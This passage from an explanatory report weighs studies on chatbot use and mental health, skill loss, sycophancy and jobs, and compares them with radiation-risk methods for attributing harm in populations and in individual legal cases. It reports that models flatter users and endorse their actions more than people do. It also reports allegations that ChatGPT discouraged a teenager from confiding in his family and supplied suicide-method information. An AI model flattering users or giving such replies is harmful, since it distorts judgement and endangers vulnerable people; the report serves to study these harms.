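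The researchers conclude that AI is unlikely to make most American adults more depressed, which goes further than their data allow. Only 3,109 of the 19,099 participants returned for the follow-up, which came less than seven months after the start. The confidence interval also includes a sizeable harm. In the larger survey, depression scores had a standard deviation of 6.7, so an increase of 0.59 points is about 0.09 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, that shift would raise a 5 per cent risk of depression to about 6 per cent. A large effect within months is therefore unlikely, but the trial could not have detected a relative risk of 1.05.

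Frequency of use may also be the wrong measure of dose. *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no association between overall use and depressive symptoms. Students who used AI for searching or translation had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for writing, programming or companionship had slightly more. These associations were all smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The link with programming seems more likely to reflect a heavy workload than an effect of the chatbot, though this is a guess.

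### Loneliness over a year

Two studies followed people for about a year, the longest follow-up of chatbot users' mental health so far. Folk and Dunn (2026) studied more than 2,000 adults in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, the participants lived in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia and answered four surveys during the year.

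The result depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more isolated. On a broader and more stable scale of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict a decline, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

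In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how much each user had made chatbots part of daily life, used them for company, and confided in them. Users who scored high on any of these measures at the start tended to score high a year later, and those who still scored high had lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the association between high scores and lower well-being.

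Through continued heavy use, a difference of one standard deviation in early use corresponded to a tiny difference in later well-being, 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The order of events is also uncertain because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time. A user may have lost touch with friends, felt worse and then turned to the chatbot.

Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The odds of returning fell by more than a third for each standard deviation of heavier use at the start, and by about a quarter for each standard deviation of higher well-being. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but they could not find out what had happened to the people who did not return. Their analysis included the 108 returning participants who had stopped using chatbots, which avoids studying only the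 people whom chatbots suit. The results were similar when these participants were excluded.

### Trials that assigned people a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that is probably the best-known experiment on chatbots and loneliness. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

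On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The study had no group that abstained, so the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the season, had caused either change. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than those who spent less, even after adjustment for their starting scores. Participants chose how long to talk, so this comparison was not randomised, although it is often presented as a result of a randomised trial. A bad month might have led some participants to talk more.

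The differences between the randomly assigned groups were small. For the same time spent, people who used either voice scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4 than those who typed. People assigned personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those with a free choice, but less dependent on the chatbot. These comparisons are not purely random, because they adjust for time spent, which the type of chatbot affected. People used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text.

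*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a British trial that came closer to giving people a measured dose. The researchers found a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. Adding or subtracting this direction made the model warmer or more formal, in precise steps from −1 to +1. They randomly assigned 2,028 adults to one of five versions of the model and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

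The warmer versions made people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and increased their wish for future AI companionship. Attachment peaked at a setting of +0.5 and was lower at +1, where the model's displays of emotion apparently put people off. Commercial models released in 2025 had a median of about +0.3, not far from the peak. If other effects of chatbots rise and then fall in the same way, a straight line like the one regulators assume for radiation could be badly wrong.

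Kirk and colleagues also found that 23 per cent of participants wanted the AI more but liked it less as the month went on, a pattern that resembles early dependence. They estimate one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 if the warm version also discussed personal problems. The people who showed the pattern were not ill, and four weeks is too short to know whether any of them became dependent.

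The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05). This estimate is far more precise than the one from the American trial emulation, but it compares warm chatbots with cold ones, not with having no chatbot. People assigned to discuss personal problems ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they did no worse than people who had talked to the AI only once, so the researchers suspect that discussing personal problems deprived people of a benefit rather than harmed them. The study did not randomly assign people to the single-conversation group, which makes this comparison weaker than the others.

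*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a small trial that did include people who used no chatbot. Researchers assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming. A trial of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so this one could easily have missed effects as small as those in the larger studies.

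### Chatbots designed as treatment

*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines seven randomised trials with 533 participants and finds that the agents slightly reduced depressive symptoms, by 0.25 standard deviations (0.02 to 0.48). It finds no significant effect on loneliness.

Results for automated versions of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, are less consistent. In *Efficacy of AI-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy interventions for anxiety and depressive symptoms*, 4 of 16 programs reduced depressive symptoms when researchers counted everyone who had started. All four followed rules written in advance, so their results provide little evidence about conversations with general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are more widely used.

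### Counts of people in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07 per cent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent show unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15 per cent have conversations that contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07 per cent is about 560,000 people and 0.15 per cent is about 1.2 million.

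These figures show that many users are in distress, but not how many people ChatGPT has harmed. In national surveys, about 5 per cent of American adults report having seriously thought about suicide in the past year. Many such people would appear in ChatGPT's logs even if the product had no effect on anyone. To estimate an effect, researchers would need the rate among similar people who don't use ChatGPT, or the same users' rate before they started using it.

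False alarms add to the uncertainty. Suppose 500 in every million users really show one of these signs. A detector that finds 400 of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest will report about 1,400 people, or 0.14 per cent, about 1,000 of them wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that later figures may not be comparable because its definitions and methods will change. A regular count with fixed definitions would be more useful for detecting a trend.

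For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Danish researchers searched the notes of 53,974 people treated by psychiatric services in central Denmark between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings suggested by ChatGPT. Of the 10.7 million notes, 181 contained one of these words, and they came from 126 patients. Two researchers read the 181 notes and judged that chatbots might have harmed 38 of the patients.

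Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. Fewer than five patients had depression as the main problem. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, for example to learn about their illness or to feel less lonely.

The true number of harmed patients could be higher than 38, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, or lower, because some patients would have become ill anyway. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, told Aarhus University that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. That seems a reasonable warning to psychiatrists. The search reveals very little about depression, because a psychiatrist has an obvious reason to record that a patient's delusions involve ChatGPT, but no such reason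 to record that a depressed patient uses it every evening.

### Whether experienced doctors lose skill

The most widely discussed evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

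Lost skill is only one possible explanation. The study had no comparison clinics without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The doctors did about 1,380 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the first, and may have been more hurried. Even with the software's help, they found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided in the first period, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions had also changed.

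The study was possible because clinics already record how often doctors find adenomas, as a measure of quality. Few other occupations have such a routine measure of what people can do without AI. The software in the study also does only one narrow task, so the results may not apply to doctors or other professionals who use chatbots.

### Learning with AI

Evidence on people who are still learning is stronger because researchers can randomly decide who gets AI and then test everyone without it. In an Anthropic trial, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete coding tasks with an unfamiliar software library (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). Those with AI averaged 50 per cent in a quiz shortly afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. The AI group was not significantly faster either, as Fan notes in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*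 (2026). People who asked the AI for explanations tended to learn more than those who let it write the code, but participants chose how to use it, and the more motivated ones may have preferred explanations.

Fan reviews other trials, whose results vary widely:

| Trial | Participants | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a standard GPT-4 tutor | About 1,000 school pupils, including other groups | Exam scores 17% lower |
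| Mathematics with a tutor that gives hints | The same trial | No detectable difference |
| Study with an unrestricted chatbot | 120 | 11 points lower after 45 days |
| Access to an AI assistant, supervised test | 211 | 0.27 standard deviations higher, mostly lasting a week |
| Practising empathic conversation with AI feedback | 968 | 0.98 standard deviations better |

In the mathematics trial, the standard tutor raised pupils' scores by 48 per cent while they were using it. A school that looked only at homework would have thought the pupils were learning much faster. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127 per cent without the later loss, so the loss probably came from how the standard tutor gave help and not from AI as such.

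Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a similar gap between assisted and unassisted performance in logic puzzles. They varied the price of asking an AI for help, and people asked more often when it was lower. Those who had asked did worse once the AI was gone, and their earlier scores overstated what they could do alone. Weaker players may have asked more often, so the researchers estimated each person's starting ability separately, and still found that people who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more.

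Most of these tests came within hours or days of the lesson. Websites that measure skill continuously have longer records. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice showed stronger signs of reliance on AI improved more slowly, but there was no such link among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. The contests may have selected people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. However, the study has no direct record of AI use, and people losing interest in programming might both improve slowly and let AI do the work.

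Fan also describes an adaptive-learning platform with 3.2 million interactions. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve. They then remembered less in supervised tests but scored higher in unsupervised ones. This is what one would expect if students were handing work to AI, although the platform could not detect whether they were. Company logs, by contrast, record how students use AI. Anthropic classified nearly half of 574,740 student conversations with Claude as direct requests for an answer or a finished product, but it had no test results for the students.

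Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in a Stanford review could test cause and effect, Education Week reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (November 2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work, but neither helped consistently. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence on AI use and depression, but it only covers learning a particular lesson. Nobody has yet shown that a student who relied on AI at 15 is less capable at 20.

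### Flattery and judgement

People may also lose the habit of judging for themselves. Sharma and colleagues rated 1.5 million Claude conversations. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, one in 2,100 to distort their moral judgements, and one in 6,000 to take over their decisions. Milder cases were much more common. These rates rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and users gave the worrying conversations higher ratings than others.

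The rise could come from changes in the model, in its users or in what people felt comfortable discussing. Even small percentages can involve many people, since a service with 10 million conversations a day would have about 7,700 in the first category. But the ratings measure the potential for harm, not whether harm occurred.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends than those who received more critical advice. They also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

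Because participants were randomly chosen to receive flattering advice, the advice almost certainly caused these differences. The experiments measured intentions within minutes, so nobody knows whether participants treated their friends or partners differently a month later. If they did, part of the harm would have fallen on people who had never used the chatbot.

The British trial suggests that studies of single conversations can miss some effects on people's beliefs. After four weeks, participants who had talked to the warmer versions were more likely than others to believe that AI systems are really conscious, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. Kirk and colleagues found no significant difference after a single conversation. This is one of the few results so far in which an effect appeared only with repeated exposure.

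### Jobs and pay in Denmark

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard used their linked surveys of Danish workers to compare changes in pay and hours between chatbot users and other workers. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, but chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects larger than about 1 per cent.

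This is the most precise null result in the field, and it uses registers that cover everyone, so workers who changed jobs stayed in the data. But the data cover only about two years after ChatGPT's release, when chatbots were much less capable than those of 2026. The comparison could also miss harm to people who were never hired. Fan cites early studies that found falling recruitment of junior staff at companies that adopted AI. Young people who cannot get the jobs in which they would have learned a profession could be worse off because of AI without appearing in any study of AI users.

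### What each study could have detected

| Study | Dose measure | Comparison group | Follow-up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlis and colleagues, survey | Reported frequency of use | Less frequent users | None | More depression among daily users |
| Perlis and colleagues, trial emulation | Use several times a week or more | Less frequent users | Under 7 months | No significant effect on depression |
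| Folk and Dunn | Reported social use | People whose use changed differently | 12 months | Mixed results for loneliness |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reported intensity, companionship and disclosure | Lighter and former users | About 12 months | Slightly lower well-being |
| Fang and colleagues | Minutes a day | Other versions and topics, lighter users | 4 weeks | Heavier users lonelier and more dependent |
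| Kirk and colleagues | Set level of warmth | Colder versions | 4 weeks | More attachment, no change in health |
| OpenAI | None | None | One week at a time | Share of users with signs of crisis |
| Danish psychiatric records | Mention in a clinical note | None | Up to 33 months of notes | 38 possible cases of harm |
| Polish colonoscopy study | AI introduced at the clinic | Same clinics beforehand | 3 months | Fewer adenomas found |
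| Anthropic coding trial | Access to AI | Programmers without AI | Same day | Lower quiz scores |
| *When the Scaffold Stays On* | Signs of AI reliance in practice records | Users with weaker signs | About 3 years since ChatGPT | Slower improvement in some groups |
| Anthropic disempowerment study | None for each person | None | One conversation | Rare severe potential for harm |
| Flattery experiments | Flattering or critical advice | People given the other kind | Minutes | Less willingness to make amends |
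| Danish jobs study | Reported use | Workers who did not use chatbots | About 2 years | No effect on pay or hours |

None of these studies could have detected an effect delayed by several years. The Codeforces records go back to 2018, but chatbots existed for only the last three years they cover. The earliest of the 13 breast cancers in Mackenzie's sanatorium group appeared eight years after treatment, so a study no longer than these would have missed all 13. The AI studies also tested models that most people no longer use, which Parikh and colleagues describe as evidence lagging behind the technology.

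The two Danish projects are the easiest to extend, because researchers can find the same people again through their personal identification numbers. Online surveys would be much harder. A year after the first survey of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues tried to reach the respondents again, but about 60 per cent had left the recruitment website.

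## Linking a harm to its cause in populations and in single cases

A long study may eventually find more depression among heavy chatbot users than among otherwise similar people. A depressed user who sued the company would still have to show that the chatbot had caused that particular illness. A government that planned to give every pupil a chatbot would want to know how many more cases to expect. These are three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence:

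- Exposure raised the rate of a harm in a population. Researchers show this by comparing groups, as they did with the Canadian tuberculosis patients.
- Exposure caused one person's harm. Sometimes the injury itself is good evidence, as with an X-ray burn. For cancer or depression, the best available answer is usually a probability.
- A planned exposure will cause a certain number of harms. This is a forecast, and it assumes that results from past exposures apply to the new one.

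### Attributing effects and inferring risks

The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) reviews the evidence on radiation for the General Assembly. In 2012 it distinguished between attributing an effect, which means establishing that a past exposure caused harm that has occurred, and inferring a risk, which means estimating the harm that an exposure might cause, using evidence from elsewhere.

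What investigators can attribute depends mainly on the dose:

| Absorbed dose | UNSCEAR's category | What investigators can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 mGy | High | That radiation caused a tissue reaction in one patient |
| 100 to 1,000 mGy | Moderate | That radiation raised the cancer rate in a large enough group |
| 10 to 100 mGy | Low | Usually only a risk |
| Below 10 mGy | Very low | Only a risk |

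Even after a high dose, nobody can be certain that radiation caused a particular patient's cancer. UNSCEAR makes a partial exception for diseases that are rare without radiation, such as thyroid cancer in children. Because children's thyroids are also very sensitive to radiation, it is a plausible cause when a child who received a high dose develops this cancer.

The 100 mGy boundary reflects what researchers knew in 2012. Richardson and colleagues have since found that cancer deaths among nuclear workers rose with dose even below that level. UNSCEAR never claimed that low doses were safe. Its chair, Wolfgang Weiss, told delegates that effects below 100 mSv were biologically plausible, according to the United Nations' *Fourth Committee Approves Resolution Endorsing Scientific Committee's Intention to Conclude Assessment*.

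### Counting cases that nobody can identify

Analysts have often estimated the toll of a radiation accident by multiplication. If 10 million people each receive 1 mSv, and the risk is about 5 per cent per sievert (the rounded figure behind international safety standards), the estimate is 10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05, or 500 cases.

UNSCEAR advises against this calculation when the doses are no higher than those from natural sources. The calculation assumes that the risk per sievert stays the same at tiny doses, and nobody could check the result, because more than 4 million of the same people would develop cancer anyway. People also tend to repeat such totals without their caveats. In 2005 a UN-led forum projected that up to 4,000 people could eventually die from the radiation released at Chernobyl, which was easy to misread as a count of confirmed deaths. A book published four years later put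 the number at 985,000.

Critics accuse UN bodies of playing down harm. Global Issues' *U.N. Downplays Health Effects of Nuclear Radiation* (2013) quotes the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, who called an agreement between the World Health Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency a scandal. Her complaint is about the agencies' independence and does not show that their figures are wrong.

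A more serious objection is that people can be harmed even if nobody can count them. If each of 10 million people bears a small but real risk, some of them will fall ill. An agency that refused to estimate the number of illnesses would have no reason to prefer a release that gave a small dose to a thousand people over one that gave the same dose to 10 million. A polluter could also escape blame by spreading its waste more thinly.

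Weiss reported that 170 workers at the Fukushima nuclear plant had received more than 100 mSv from the accident there in March 2011. By McLean and colleagues' rule of thumb, 170 people who each received 100 mSv would have about two additional cancers in their lifetimes, on top of 71 from other causes, and no study could detect so small an increase. *No Immediate Health Risks from Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (UN Information Service, 2013) reports UNSCEAR's conclusion that it was unlikely that any future health effects among the public and the vast majority of workers could be attributed to the accident. This is probably correct, but it does not mean that nobody will be harmed. Argentina's delegate had told the UN meeting in 2012 that the absence of attributable effects was "good news", but the accident was then only 20 months old, and most cancers it might cause would not appear for years.

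UNSCEAR accepts projections for comparing options, such as ways to spend a health budget, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. It asks analysts to apply the method consistently, take full account of the uncertainty and treat the projected cases as notional. Weiss put the uncertainty in risk estimates at a factor of three, and at very low doses the true effect could also be zero. An agency could therefore publish a range of 0 to 1,500 cases in the example above. The million extra cases a year calculated earlier for a billion AI users should also be reported as a notional range, which is a reason to pay for research but not a count of victims.

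### The assigned share

To estimate the probability that radiation caused one person's cancer, specialists start with a group of similar people. If 100 cases would have occurred without exposure and the relative risk (RR) is 1.5, there will be 150 cases, of which 50 are extra. The assigned share is the extra cases divided by all the cases, or one-third. In general, exposure turns every case into RR cases, of which RR − 1 are extra:

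assigned share = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

Howe and McLaughlin's formula for deaths from breast cancer, in *Breast cancer mortality between 1950 and 1987*, gives the relative risk for a dose of D sieverts at age A:

RR = 1 + 0.52 × D × exp[−0.10 × (A − 15)]

For a woman who received 1 Sv at age 20, the exponent is −0.10 × 5, or −0.5, and exp(−0.5) is 0.607. Multiplying by 0.52 gives an excess relative risk of 0.32. The relative risk is 1.32, and the assigned share is 0.32 ÷ 1.32, or 24 per cent. Other doses and ages give these results:

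| Dose | Age at exposure | Relative risk | Assigned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Sv | 15 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 1 Sv | 20 | 1.32 | 24% |
| 2 Sv | 30 | 1.23 | 19% |
| 2 Sv | 15 | 2.04 | 51% |

A civil court usually asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If the assigned share is the only evidence, it must exceed one-half, which happens only when the relative risk exceeds 2. The relative risk reaches 2 at a dose of about 1.9 Sv for a woman exposed at 15 and at 8.6 Sv for a woman exposed at 30.

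American courts have disagreed about this test. Schachtman Law (2011), a lawyer's blog, cites a 1982 case over swine flu vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves. The court reasoned that if vaccinated people had more than twice the usual risk, the vaccine had probably caused any given vaccinated patient's illness. But in 1999 a federal appeals court rejected a trial court's "doubling dose" analysis in litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. According to Schachtman Law, another appeals court held ten years later that Texas law requires a doubled risk.

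A strict test, under which people win their claims only if the product caused more than half of the cases, gives arbitrary results for large groups. If a product raises the number of cases from 1,000 to 1,900, it has caused 900 of them, or 47 per cent, and nobody wins. If it raises the number to 2,100, it has caused 52 per cent, and all 2,100 people win, including 1,000 who would have become ill anyway.

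### Why the share may not be the probability

Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, show that the assigned share can be far below the true probability of causation. They imagine soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test, 24 of whom develop leukaemia within 20 years. Without the radiation, 18 would have developed it in that time, so the 6 extra cases are 25 per cent of the total.

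Two different biological processes could produce these numbers. Radiation might have caused six new leukaemias and had no effect on the other 18, in which case the probability that it caused any one soldier's leukaemia is 25 per cent. Or it might have made every leukaemia appear five years early. Without radiation, six of the soldiers would have become ill after the 20 years were over, and the other 18 within the 20 years but later than they did. In that case radiation contributed to all 24 leukaemias, and the probability is 100 per cent. Even a perfect study that compared the number of cases over 20 years could not distinguish between these possibilities.

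The difference matters in court. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts count an exposure as a cause if, without it, the harm would have happened later or not at all. Greenland and Robins give the example of a soldier killed by a machine gun ten seconds before a shell hits his trench. The gunfire caused his death, even if the shell would have killed him anyway.

For this reason, *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean tobacco case, treats the share as a lower bound on the probability of causation. Even when the relative risk is below 2, the exposure may be more likely than not to have caused the illness. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, complains that experts equate the share with this probability so often that the error has entered judicial precedents and legislation.

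The share can also be too high if confounding inflated the relative risk or if the person differs from the people in the study. For example, a relative risk of 2 for all heavy chatbot users would be little evidence that chatbots caused a user's depression if it began a year before the first chat.

### How compensation schemes deal with doubt

In 2000 the US Congress created a compensation scheme for people who developed cancer after working on nuclear weapons. A worker qualifies if it is "at least as likely as not" that radiation at work caused the cancer, meaning a probability of 50 per cent or more. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Guidelines for Determining Probability of Causation* (2002) prescribe the calculation. Government scientists estimate the worker's dose for each year. A computer program then combines the doses with details such as sex, year of birth, date of diagnosis and,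 for lung cancer, smoking history. Its risk estimates come mainly from data on the atomic bomb survivors.

The program produces a range of possible shares because the dose, the risk per unit of dose, and how well Japanese results apply to Americans are all uncertain. For instance, if a dose of radiation doubled a cancer rate from 10 to 20 in Japan and the usual American rate is 40, the same dose might double the American rate to 80 or add 10 to make it 50. The assigned share would be 50 per cent in the first case and 20 per cent in the second.

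By law, officials use the upper 99 per cent credibility limit for the share rather than the middle of the range. By the program's estimate, the true share has only a 1 per cent chance of exceeding this limit. For example, a cancer with a central excess relative risk of 0.32 has a central share of 24 per cent. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the true excess relative risk is at least 3.5 times as high, its upper limit is 1.12 and the share at that limit is 53 per cent, so the worker receives compensation.

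If 1,000 workers were in this position and the central estimate were right, radiation would have caused about 240 of their cancers. The scheme would pay all 1,000, including about 760 whose cancers had other causes. A rule based on the central estimate would leave all 1,000 unpaid, including the 240 whom radiation had harmed. Congress accepted paying many people whom radiation had not harmed so that few of its victims would go unpaid. This is defensible because the government exposed the workers and was responsible for the records. But if the share is reliably known to be about 5 per cent, the scheme rejects all 1,000 claims, including those of the 50 or so workers whom radiation made ill.

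The rule also favours workers whose cancers researchers understand poorly. If a worker's central share is 10 per cent and the upper limit for the excess relative risk is four times the central value, the upper limit for the share is 31 per cent and the claim fails. The claim succeeds if the upper limit for the risk is 12 times the central value, because the upper limit for the share is then 57 per cent. Better research could therefore reduce a worker's chance of compensation without changing the best estimate of the risk.

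By 30 July 2026, officials had completed 53,209 dose estimates, of which 13,652, or 26 per cent, had led to a probability of at least 50 per cent that radiation caused the worker's cancer (Marion-Moss (2026), in *Program Update*). Claims succeeded more often for workers with several separate cancers (30.5 per cent) than for those with one (23.4 per cent) (CDC, 2026). One reason is that radiation need only have caused one of the cancers. If the probability that radiation caused each of two cancers is 30 per cent, and the two are independent, the probability that it caused at least one is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 per cent.

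The shares calculated for rejected claims are often higher than a best estimate would be. NIOSH, the institute that estimates the doses, explains that it saves time by deliberately overestimating the dose when a claim will probably fall well below 50 per cent. A claim that fails even with the exaggerated dose would also fail with a careful estimate. The scheme has a separate route, the Special Exposure Cohort, for groups of workers whose doses nobody can estimate adequately. These workers can receive compensation for any of a list of cancers without a calculation, so poor records do not automatically prevent them from being compensated.

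Britain's nuclear industry compensates workers with cancer on a sliding scale, based on the probability that radiation caused the disease. In the 1970s and early 1980s, families sued British Nuclear Fuels over workers' cancers. The trade union Prospect recalls that some cases lasted more than five years and were stressful for the families and expensive for both sides. The company and its unions agreed on a compensation scheme in November 1982. The scheme pays part of the full amount from a probability of 20 per cent and all of it from 50 per cent. At 24 per cent, a worker receives a quarter. A sliding scale matches payments to the harm done more closely than a rule that pays nothing at 49 per cent.

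Other countries also calculate such probabilities. South Korea has done so in compensation cases since 2005, according to *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018). *ProZES* describes a program that relies on data from the atomic bomb survivors, as the American one does, but combines several risk models and treats dose rate differently, so the two programs can calculate different probabilities for the same worker.

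### Why a depressed user could not prove a case

If heavy chatbot use had a relative risk of 1.02 for depression, the assigned share would be 0.02 ÷ 1.02, or about 2 per cent. No user could win a lawsuit with that evidence alone, even if the company accepted the relative risk. With a relative risk of 1.05, the share would still be only about 5 per cent, so a company could cause the 25,000 extra cases in the earlier example and win every lawsuit.

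A scheme as generous as the American one would not help either. The upper limit would reach 50 per cent only if there were at least a 1 per cent chance that the true excess relative risk was at least 50 times the central estimate of 0.02. Evidence that uncertain would hardly justify a compensation scheme.

An average relative risk can hide a small group of users with a much stronger claim. An average of 1.02 could mean that every user's risk rises by 2 per cent, or that the risk triples for 1 per cent of users and stays the same for the rest. For a user in the small group, the share of the risk attributable to AI would be 67 per cent. If researchers could identify that group, perhaps by age or an earlier illness, its members might be able to prove their cases.

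Benefits to some users may also cancel out harm to others in the statistics. If a chatbot caused depression in 30 people and prevented it in 30 others, the relative risk would be 1 and the assigned share zero, although 30 people had been harmed. This is more plausible for chatbots than for X-rays, since some lonely people find comfort in chatbots.

### Deaths with a transcript

Several families have sued AI companies over the suicides of people who had confided in a chatbot. The families have records of the conversations, so their cases don't depend on a relative risk. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods of suicide. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

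*INFERENCE*, a paper on medical evidence in court, contrasts a death from a knife wound to the heart with a lifelong smoker's death from lung cancer. Nobody needs statistics to explain the stabbing, but the case against smoking rests on smokers having 25 times the usual risk. A chatbot case with a transcript is more like the stabbing, because the transcript can show what the user asked, what the chatbot replied and whether the user's plans changed afterwards.

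But a transcript does not show what would have happened without the chatbot. In its November 2025 response to the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI said that Adam Raine had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. An earlier history would not rule out the chatbot as a cause, because someone can have suicidal thoughts for years without acting on them, and hastening a death is still a harm. A harmful reply also does not prove that the user acted because of it. A court has to weigh the order of events, the person's other messages and the accounts of people who knew them.

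At the worldwide rate of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, any group as large as ChatGPT's 800 million users would have about 72,000 suicides a year. The fact that someone who died by suicide had used a chatbot therefore matters much less than the content of the conversations in judging whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

In one of the best-known cases, Megan Garcia sued the companion service Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury has ruled on causation. Settlements can compensate families, but they leave open how a court would weigh a transcript against a history of illness.

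Lawsuits of this kind give companies a strong reason to prevent dangerous replies and to respond better to users in crisis. They give companies much less reason to prevent a slight rise in depression, since no single reply would stand out in a depressed user's transcript. They might also lead companies to keep fewer records. A court or compensation fund could discourage this by treating missing logs as the Special Exposure Cohort treats missing doses, so a company could not defeat a claim by deleting the evidence.

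### When several products contributed

Many people use more than one chatbot, which complicates even a strong case. *Individual causal attribution in occupational disease claims* recommends first checking that good evidence links the exposure to the disease at all, then estimating the size of the effect and dividing it among the causes. One method it suggests for the division is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. An example with invented numbers shows why a special method is necessary:

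| Products used by the same group | Cases of depression |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100 |
| Chatbot A only | 120 |
| Chatbot B only | 110 |
| Both | 150 |

Together, chatbots A and B added 50 of the 150 cases. Without A there would have been 110 cases, so 40 depended on A. Without B there would have been 120, so 30 depended on B. If each company had to pay for the cases that depended on its product, the two would pay for 70 cases instead of 50, because the 20 cases that required both products would be counted twice.

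The Shapley value averages the number of cases each product adds when it comes first and when it comes second. A adds 20 cases if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, an average of 30. B adds 10 or 30, an average of 20. These averages add up to 50. A's share of all 150 cases is 20 per cent and B's is 13 per cent. Even the combined 33 per cent is too low for a user to win under the doubled-risk test.

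The division is fair in that it splits the 20 shared cases equally between the products, but a court might prefer to hold the more careless company responsible for more of them. The method also requires data on people who used only A, only B and neither. Such data will be scarce if most heavy users have several accounts.

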